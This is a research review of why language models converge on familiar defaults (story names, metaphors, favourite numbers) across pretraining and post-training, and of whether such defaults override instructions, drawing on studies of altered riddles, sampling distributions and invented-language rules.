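Hamilton and Mimno studied a default that pretraining does not seem to explain. They gave each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of four models (a small OLMo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), which produced 20,000 stories. They used another model to list the first names, settings and professions in every story, and a statistical cut-off to separate the most common words from the rest.

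The list has eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting *lighthouse*, and the professions *keeper*, *clockmaker*, *baker*, *fisherman*, *librarian*, *mayor* and *conductor*. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. Elias appears in 26.5% and Elara in 13.1%. 56% of Claude's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Because the 11 words came from these same stories, the 88.3% shows that the models have strong defaults, but not that anything famous pulls on them. For a reference, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the public training text of OLMo 3. These are the rates per million words for four of them:

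| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Fiction in post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

Elara is almost absent from novels, so it is a default but not a canonical exemplar.

The pull likely comes from the post-training text. Of its 78,958 stories, 3,053 (about 4%) include at least one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories are fan fiction or contain adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but did not test, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the harmless lighthouse stories as the safest pattern to follow.

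Hamilton and Mimno also did not retrain a model without the 3,053 stories, so the trace is only a correlation. Some of these stories are probably irrelevant, since *mayor* is about as common in post-training fiction as in novels. The 8.0% for preference data is also hard to interpret, because they counted only the preferred reply in each pair. If the rejected replies mention Elias just as often, that stage did not train the model to favour him.

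Post-training text explains the name Elara well but the lighthouse setting only weakly. Elara is about 90 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, while *lighthouse* is only about twice as common. Even Elara is 11 times as common in the models' stories as in the post-training fiction, so the models did not just reproduce the frequencies in their training text.

About three-quarters of the post-training stories come from datasets built on WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT, so a chatbot probably wrote most of them. OLMo 3 may have learned the name Elara from older models, but that wouldn't explain why those models used it so often.

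### Metaphors that base models already favour

Famous metaphors give a different result. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their favourite metaphors in pretraining and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. The researchers asked models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, and recorded what each metaphor compared its topic to.

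The researchers gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" to complete. The answers varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as a chatbot might. With this addition, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. For the other topics, the most common answer had a share of between 16% and 56%.

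So a base model's answers can be highly concentrated before any post-training. But recent pretraining text probably contains many chatbot conversations, and an opening in a chatbot's style may lead the base model to imitate chatbots, including the metaphors they use most. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility to explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models. Repeating the test on a base model whose training text predates chatbots would show how much this imitation contributes to the concentration.

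The examples in the prompt also affect the answers. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. After three less conventional ones, the river's share was 27%, and 71% of the answers were spread over 26 comparisons other than a river or a thief. A base model therefore has many distributions of answers, and the opening of the prompt selects one, so there is no single favourite answer for post-training to expose.

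Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can change the favourites. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, which taught it the format without mentioning a river. Favourites appeared anyway, with an average share of 39%. They then added one metaphor for each of the five topics and trained new versions:

| Metaphor added | Example | Share of answers that used the comparison |
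|---|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | Time is a river | 48–92% |
| Its sixth favourite | Time is a thief | 1–12% |
| An implausible comparison with food | Time is a sandwich | 0% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their results support a weaker claim, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. When the data contained only one copy, the model never used the metaphor, even though it saw that copy 14 times during training. Five copies make up about 0.5% of this small dataset. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger, and a cliché from an older chatbot could appear in them thousands of times.

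The favourites also changed between stages. Llama's base version with the chatbot opening and its fine-tuned version had the same favourite for only two of the five topics, a river for time and a shadow for doubt. The favourite changed from a bridge to a map for language, and from a light to a compass for hope.

Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text, so they infer its role from how base models behave. A preliminary check suggested that frequency in the text alone can't predict the favourite, which agrees with Parikh's result for single words.

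### The census at each stage of training

Parikh ran the One-Word Census prompts on saved versions of open models from each stage of training, with 20 samples per prompt. The table shows how often each version gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models in the main census.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
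|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest increase comes at supervised fine-tuning in all three models. Part of this increase only reflects the model learning to answer, because a base model may continue "Name a tree" with something other than a tree. Parikh therefore also took the six or so most common census answers in each category and checked which one had the highest probability under the base model. This was the census's top answer in 56 to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance.

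For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the top answer's share of the probability on the six candidates rose from 44% to 58%. For most categories, pretraining seems to determine the top answer, and fine-tuning seems to add some of the concentration on it. The 56 to 68% probably overstates the agreement, because the candidates came from finished models and so excluded words that only the base model favours.

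*Serendipity* does not fit this pattern. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 answers to "Pick a word", so the word's true rate is probably below 1.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference optimisation then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

*Serendipity* appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, a model uses an invented tool that returns a random word, and the tool returns *serendipity* 21 times, more than any other word. A model could plausibly learn from these examples how to answer "Pick a word", but nobody has retrained the model without them. They also can't explain why *serendipity* made up 46% of the answers across the whole census, since the finished OLMo model rarely outputs it.

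Later training can also change the choice in ordinary categories. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 models come from the same pretraining run, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of these differences are probably noise, because V3.2's answers vary a lot and there are only eight samples.

### Random numbers

The strongest evidence against a fixed favourite comes from requests for a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of 15 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Ansari computed each number's probability directly rather than by sampling, multiplying the probability that the model writes the number by the probability that it then stops. Without the second factor, the probability of 1 would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

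The measure of concentration is the distance from a uniform distribution:

distance = ½ × the sum of |probability of the number − 1/N| over all N numbers

The distance from uniform is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, this distance rose after tuning in all 15 pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, which is almost the maximum. The probability of 17 rose from 3% to 99.96%.

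A base model's favourite number did not predict the tuned model's favourite. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before tuning but gave 15 a probability of 99.3% afterwards. According to Ansari's figures, the favourite stayed the same in only three of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Pairing the models at random would give about 3.5 matches, because 17 and 15 are common favourites in both groups.

This is weaker evidence against the pretraining account than it looks, because several base models had hardly any favourite. The OLMo 2 base model gave its top number, 19, a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% under a uniform choice. On shorter ranges, base and tuned models mostly agree. When the range was 1 to 10, 7 was the favourite in 11 of 16 tests of base models and 28 of 33 tests of tuned ones. People also favour 7. In four older studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when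 asked for a number from 0 to 9. So most base models already prefer the number in this study that comes closest to a canonical exemplar.

Tuning also seems to make models avoid multiples of 10. When choosing numbers between 1 and 100, base models picked multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did. Some of the differences between the two groups may come from the prompts, because the tuned models received a plain request while the base models first saw two worked examples.

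In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested 100 openings for each of 15 random-choice tasks, from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". The base versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 gave very different distributions for different openings. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening made almost no difference, and the single remaining distribution was close to one of the base model's 100. Later training stages mostly raised the probability of numbers that were already common in that distribution.

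If this holds for Ansari's models, the tuned favourite may have been in the base model under an opening Ansari did not try. But Samanta and colleagues found the match by comparing the distributions from all 100 openings with the fine-tuned model's answers and taking the closest. With so many candidates, a fairly close match is easy to find. They also matched one model's base version to another's fine-tuned version, but chose that match the same way. A real prediction would require choosing the opening before looking at the fine-tuned model. For open-ended requests, such as a colour or a metaphor for time, they found no match among the 100 openings.

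### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that post-training would strengthen existing favourites because people who rate replies tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more when they have seen them before, and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

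To look for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and measured each reply's typicality by the probability that a base model gives to its text. The more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

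These results show that raters favour probable text, but not that familiarity is the only reason. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more probable and more helpful than a confusing one that is equally correct. Probable text also need not mention a famous example, since a reply about an obscure tree can use very ordinary prose.

If the bias is real, its effect follows from the formula for preference optimisation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a β that is larger when training ties the model more tightly to its starting point, so it equals 1 divided by the β in the formula from Dierking and colleagues. Adding α × the log-probability of a reply to its reward gives:

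odds of A over B after training = (odds before)^γ × exp((quality of A − quality of B) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Suppose a base model's odds of *oak* over *hornbeam* are 3 to 1 and raters consider the answers equally good. With γ = 4, the odds become 3⁴, or 81 to 1, so *oak*'s share of the two answers rises from 75% to almost 99%. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.25 would have the same effect. For long replies, we can't use the measured α directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply.

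Typicality bias can explain why a modest preference for a famous answer becomes a very strong one. It can't explain why a different answer becomes the favourite, because γ never changes which of two equally good answers is more likely. If *serendipity* is rare in the base model, this bias makes it rarer. It would also make 15 rarer in Qwen3-1.7B, where 15 started out behind 17.

The timing of the loss in variety also limits how much raters' tastes can explain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B and found that the score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the stage that uses preference ratings. Raters' tastes could still enter earlier if the fine-tuning examples come from chatbots already trained on ratings.

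### Why studies disagree about the stage

According to a summary by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and preference optimisation removes it. In Parikh's figures and those for Tülu's poems, fine-tuning appears to remove it instead. The result probably depends on the training data, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest. They compared versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model but went through different post-training. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's variety.

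| Post-training data | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples from two other models | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Examples from a wider range of sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The middle version started from the fine-tuned model in the first row, so training on a wider range of examples must have restored some variety before preference optimisation reduced it again. That starting point also means the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. Still, the comparison shows that studying one model isn't enough to determine which stage is generally responsible.

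The last row shows that post-training doesn't always cause narrowing. On creative writing, the versions trained only by reinforcement learning were about as varied as the base model, but they gained little in quality. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with over 97% for the other two versions.

Fortier and colleagues also found that replies were already similar after fine-tuning. Across four models and 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity of the replies was 0.71 to 0.81 after fine-tuning and 0.81 to 0.84 in the finished models. Without a comparable figure for the base models, these results don't show how much of the similarity fine-tuning caused.

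### Which account fits which default?

The pretraining account fits famous answers best, and these are the defaults that matter most for the pull. Base models already lean toward many of the census's top answers, the number 7, and, given a suitable opening, describing time as a river or a thief. Post-training then makes these preferences stronger and less dependent on the prompt's wording.

Elara and *serendipity* fit the post-training account better. The available evidence suggests that neither is a common answer among people, and both are far more common after fine-tuning than we would expect from pretraining. For numbers up to 30, most of the concentration comes from post-training, and the most common number may depend on small details of the training.

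One hypothesis that would cover all these cases is that a base model's stronger preferences are more likely to survive post-training. Researchers could test it on the census by checking whether the base model's probability for its favourite in each category predicts whether the finished model has the same favourite. They should include the base model's favourites among the candidates and fix several openings in advance.

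This would still be a correlation. To separate the accounts, a researcher would have to change the pretraining and post-training data independently. For example, a program could swap *oak* and *hornbeam* throughout the pretraining text, the post-training text, both or neither. The researcher would train a model on each combination and ask it for a tree:

| Pretraining text | Post-training text | Default if pretraining decides | Default if post-training decides |
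|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Oak | Oak |
| Original | Swapped | Oak | Hornbeam |
| Swapped | Original | Hornbeam | Oak |
| Swapped | Swapped | Hornbeam | Hornbeam |

The two middle rows distinguish the accounts. A further version could remove every mention of trees from the post-training text to test whether the model's answers become concentrated even without examples to copy. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds.

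Pretraining two models is expensive, so this experiment is practical only at a small scale, and small models may not have the default being studied. In 50 samples at each training stage, neither OLMo 3 7B nor Tülu 3 8B ever answered *serendipity*.

The test for Elara takes less compute because it only requires repeating OLMo 3's post-training from the public base model. A researcher could replace Elara, Elias and Mara in the post-training text with names drawn at random from novels, using different names in each story. A control run would replace three other names that occur equally often. If Elara disappears from the new model's stories and their names become more varied, the post-training text caused both the choice of Elara and the concentration on one name. If another name becomes as common as Elara was, the text only determined which name the model would repeat.

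## Does the pull show that learned tendencies beat instructions?

Suppose a user asks a model to invent a new board game and be as original as it can, and gets Starline again. This reply alone doesn't show that training overrode the instruction, because it has at least four possible explanations. The model may be unable to produce a workable game that differs much from the familiar ones. It may be able to, but "original" gives it too little guidance. It may have followed the instruction by replacing one common answer with another, if the neutral request returns plain tic-tac-toe and every request for originality returns Starline. Or it may rate the familiar game as the better reply, for example because strange games are often unplayable.

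We can tell these explanations apart by comparing replies to three kinds of instruction, but not from a single reply. The precise rule in the table could be "pieces travel around a ring of 12 spaces, and the last player to finish wins".

| Explanation | General request for originality | Ban on five in a row | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little change | Banned game returns, or the games stop working | Model breaks the rule, or the games stop working |
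| Vague request | Little change | Banned game disappears and replies spread out | Model follows the rule |
| New favourite | Old favourite falls and one other game replaces it | Banned game disappears and one other game replaces it | Model follows the rule, but whatever the rule leaves open comes out the same each time |
| Preference | Little change, unless the prompt ranks novelty above quality | Model moves to the next-best familiar game | Model picks the most familiar game that the rule allows |

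More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Inability doesn't explain the results for alien creatures, because every model on AlienBench moved far from Earth animals when the prompt asked for maximum difference. The new-favourite explanation fits the new names that appeared after name bans and the many models that answered *durian* when asked for an unusual fruit. Preference is harder to test, because a ban produces much the same result under the preference and new-favourite explanations. A researcher could tell the model that novelty matters more than playability and see whether the familiar games become rarer.

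### Asking for a 70/30 split

A request for originality doesn't specify how varied the answers should be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instead stated the distribution they wanted. For example, they told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, then made 200 separate calls at temperature 1. All 200 answers were A.

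The prompt did affect the model's answers. The model also answered A 200 times when no distribution was stated, but swapping the two percentages made it answer B 200 times. The instruction completely reversed a strong default, though the model responded as if the prompt had named the right answer instead of a mixture.

The model's internal probabilities show the same thing. The gap between its top two answers, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

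gap = ln(probability of the top answer ÷ probability of the runner-up)

A gap of 0 means A and B are equally likely, and each extra nat multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. A 70/30 split has a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85 nats. Without the instruction, GPT-4o's gap was 6.50 nats, so A was about 665 times as likely as B. The instruction widened the gap to 14.75 nats, or about 2.5 million to one, when it should have narrowed it to 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so recovering the 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

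This is one test on one model, but a second target gave a similar result. With five options and no stated distribution, the top two answers were tied. When the prompt specified shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the gap between the top two grew to more than 16 nats, so here the instruction created a favourite.

Bans worked much better. Jang and colleagues asked for random numbers and letters, then repeated each request with the most common answer forbidden by name:

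| Request | Favourite | Times the banned answer appeared | New favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 0 of 200 | 37 (52%) |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 0 of 200 | 3 (71%) |
| Letter of the alphabet | G (47%) | 0 of 200 | K (16%) |

GPT-4o obeyed the ban in all 600 calls, and probability moved to another favourite each time. The new answers were heavily concentrated for the numbers but only mildly for the letters, where 22 of the 25 permitted letters appeared. Ordinary redistribution could explain even the rise of 37, if 37 made up about 12% of the original answers.

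The two kinds of instruction also had different results within a single prompt. Jang and colleagues asked a model for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, and it answered 1 in all 200 calls. It followed the ban but not the even split. A single reply of 2, 3 or 4 would have broken the ban, but each reply of 1 was acceptable on its own. A model can miss a split such as 50/50 or 70/30 only across many replies, and this one produced each of the 200 without seeing the others.

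GPT-4o could nevertheless describe the distributions. When asked in one call for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, it came within 0.03 of the target on average, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. When it gave one answer per call, the distance was 0.52. Six rewritten prompts, including one that named the bias, reduced this to 0.43 at best. Having the model draw a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer didn't help much either. The numbers it drew weren't random, and on two of the five tasks most of its answers didn't match the number it had just written.

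The success with lists is also less impressive than it looks, because ten separate lists for each target put their items in nearly the same order. The model was laying out a pattern with the right proportions, not making 20 random draws. This result comes closest in this section to showing a real inability, but the model only had trouble spreading its answers across separate conversations, not giving any particular answer.

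Newer models vary. When asked for a number up to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers and chose its most common one 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the 70/30 split, giving its top answer 77% of the time, but on a 50/30/20 split it gave one answer 94.5% of the time.

Rewording the question also made the answers more varied. Jang and colleagues put five open questions, such as what the most important problem is, to four small models. Using a different paraphrase for each call multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average, while changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. So these models could give other answers, but they kept repeating the same ones when the wording stayed fixed.

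### Stories in invented languages

If vagueness is the problem, a precise instruction should change the output a lot, even against strong learned tendencies. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* with rules for made-up languages. To challenge the claim that models only recombine surface patterns from their training text, they chose rules whose correct output looks very unlike ordinary text, and gave no examples of it.

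One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. Each of five models wrote 50 stories of about 20 sentences in each of three conditions:

1. The prompt asked for an ordinary English story.
2. The prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story.
3. The prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language.

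The second condition controls for the tendency of words in a prompt to reappear in the reply, whatever their purpose. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs was 0% in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. All 50 of its stories in the new language had a higher share than any of its 100 English stories. The instruction to use the pairs therefore mattered far more than their presence in the prompt.

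Four of the five models showed this pattern. The exception was Llama, whose median share in the third condition was only 0.04%, not reliably different from its share in the second. Llama was the only base model, so its result doesn't count against the others.

A second experiment varied how precise the rule was. The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and mark it with the ending *-qw*. In a stricter version, the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first one and to feel random in its context. In all five models, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter wording, as the vague-request explanation predicts. However, the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

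Even precise instructions can fail. The hardest task was a translation between two invented systems with about 17 rules, whose correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer. The other models seem to have been unable to do the task, so a broken rule isn't automatically evidence of a pull.

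The stories also don't show whether precise rules reduce the pull on ideas, because Zimmerman and colleagues counted letter pairs, not plots. A precise rule changes what it covers but can leave everything else at its default, so a story full of *qw* could still be about a lighthouse keeper, and all 50 stories could have the same plot.

### Altered riddles, quotations and pictures

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If a prompt changes the riddle so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has answered the famous riddle instead of the one in the prompt.

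*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Several winning entries gave the model a simple instruction that conflicted with a strong memory. In Memo Trap, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ended in *heavy*. In Redefine, the prompt set π to 462 and asked for its first digit. In Resisting Correction, the model had to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. People found all three tasks easy, but larger models often did worse than smaller ones. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in some models that had been trained to follow instructions.

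Even these tasks have some ambiguity. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model could write *fonder* and still reach the required ending later, as in "fonder but the suitcase heavy". *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) took a related approach. It gave each of 11 kinds of task an unusual condition, such as rotated compass directions, and separately checked whether models understood that condition. The models usually did better than chance under the new conditions but much worse than on the standard versions, so they had some general skill but also relied on the familiar case.

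The models in both studies are now old. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reran the contest tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with different amounts of reasoning. On the three tasks above, accuracy mostly held steady or improved as the models reasoned for longer, except that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with reasoning on than off. This is encouraging, but the rerun didn't vary model size, so it doesn't show whether the original trend still holds.

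Newer models still make mistakes on altered versions of famous puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles, as in the cowboy example, and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. Of their errors on the altered versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model applied a trick in more than a third of them. All nine ran without reasoning, so the figures may overstate the problem for people who leave it on.

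One hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues take this as a sign that people adapt their reasoning more flexibly. But they excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and someone who has memorized the original answer might well give it to the altered version too. A fairer test would teach people the originals first.

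The evidence for a link to memorization is more convincing. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Studies of other altered puzzles found similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the stock solution. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial and found that every model did better on the hard originals. It separately counts wrong answers whose working matches the original solution almost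 exactly, which is useful because those errors point to memory.

The same thing happens with pictures. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited images of familiar subjects, for example giving a rabbit four ears, and asked 16 models to count the altered part. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on edited ones, while people scored 97.5% or more on both. The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors. Random errors would land on it about a third of the time, since three of the four options were wrong.

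Warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to "count only what you actually see" raised accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points. Turning on reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models tested. The warning therefore closed less than a tenth of the accuracy gap between the models and people. However, a model that miscounts ears may have misperceived them, which is different from reading an instruction correctly and not following it.

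Two experiments made the famous original harder to recognise. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in the image except the part to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes, such as one that gives the odds of a shared birthday among the people in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the prompt tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3. Irrelevant material would normally make a question harder, so it probably helped by hiding the resemblance.

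### Why a wrong answer is better evidence

If the cowboy leaves on Monday, the horse answer is wrong regardless of preference. Starline may be a dull reply to a request for something original, but it contradicts no fact, and a preference for playable games over strange ones could justify it. A task with a right answer largely removes the preference explanation, and one reply is enough to establish the error.

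Attributing the error to the famous version requires three more things. The original and altered tasks should differ as little as possible, so that the altered one isn't simply harder. Errors should match the original's answer more often than chance, as they do for the rabbit's ears. The altered question also has to be clear, because a reader who sees a famous riddle with one word changed may reasonably suspect a typo and answer the original. Asking the model to restate the question before it answers would help. If it restates Monday correctly and then names the horse, it has neither misread the question nor silently corrected it.

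Researchers can bring some of this clarity to open-ended tasks by adding a checkable rule. For example, the prompt "Invent a board game in which no player ever lines up pieces" leaves plenty of freedom, but Starline would clearly break the rule.

### From familiar answers to instructions in general

The strength of a default is a poor predictor of how well it resists an instruction. GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls by default, but never in 200 calls when 7 was banned. Its rate under the ban is therefore probably below 1.5%, a fall of at least 7.7 nats in log-odds. In Heuser's study, rhyme started at a similar 95% but fell by only 2.8 nats when the prompt ruled it out. The models and tasks differ, and one likely reason for the gap is that the model has to avoid a banned number only once but has to avoid rhyme at the end of every line.

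A persistent default also doesn't show that pretraining has beaten an instruction, because some defaults come from post-training. Jang and colleagues found that in three families of small models, the base versions were closer to the requested distributions than the versions trained to follow instructions, with average distances of about 0.20 against 0.34 to 0.54. The base models had the help of three worked examples. But when the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved a Qwen model's weights from the base version to the trained one, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46, so instruction training had made the model worse at following this instruction. A plausible reason is that such training rewards giving the single best answer, which is what most users want, while a 70/30 split requires varying the answer.

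Repetition across conversations is also poor evidence that a model disobeys a request for something original, because the request is ambiguous. "Original" could mean new to the user, new to the world, or different from what the model tells other people, and the model has no record of its other conversations. If 100 users ask for an original game and all receive the same unfamiliar one, each of them may have got what they asked for. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in one of their own tasks, where they instructed models to end a pattern "unexpectedly" without saying what would count.

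If a user clearly rules out rhyme and the model writes a rhyming poem anyway, it has failed to follow an instruction, wherever the habit came from. A general request for originality is also an unreliable way to get varied answers.

The altered puzzles support the wider worry that a request may get the famous answer when it closely resembles a famous request but differs in an important detail. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models replaced unusual conditions in mathematics problems and puzzles with familiar ones, even though they could follow the unusual ones. The danger should be greatest when the changed detail is small and the rest is well known, as in a standard contract with one clause reversed. Applying these results to ordinary requests is an extrapolation, because the puzzles and edited pictures were built to mislead.

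None of this shows that a model strongly pulled toward famous examples in open-ended tasks is generally worse at following instructions. To test that, a researcher would measure the pull in many models under neutral prompts, then give the same models altered puzzles and unrelated rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researcher would also have to control for overall ability, since a more capable model might follow the rules better and still name an oak every time it is asked for a tree.
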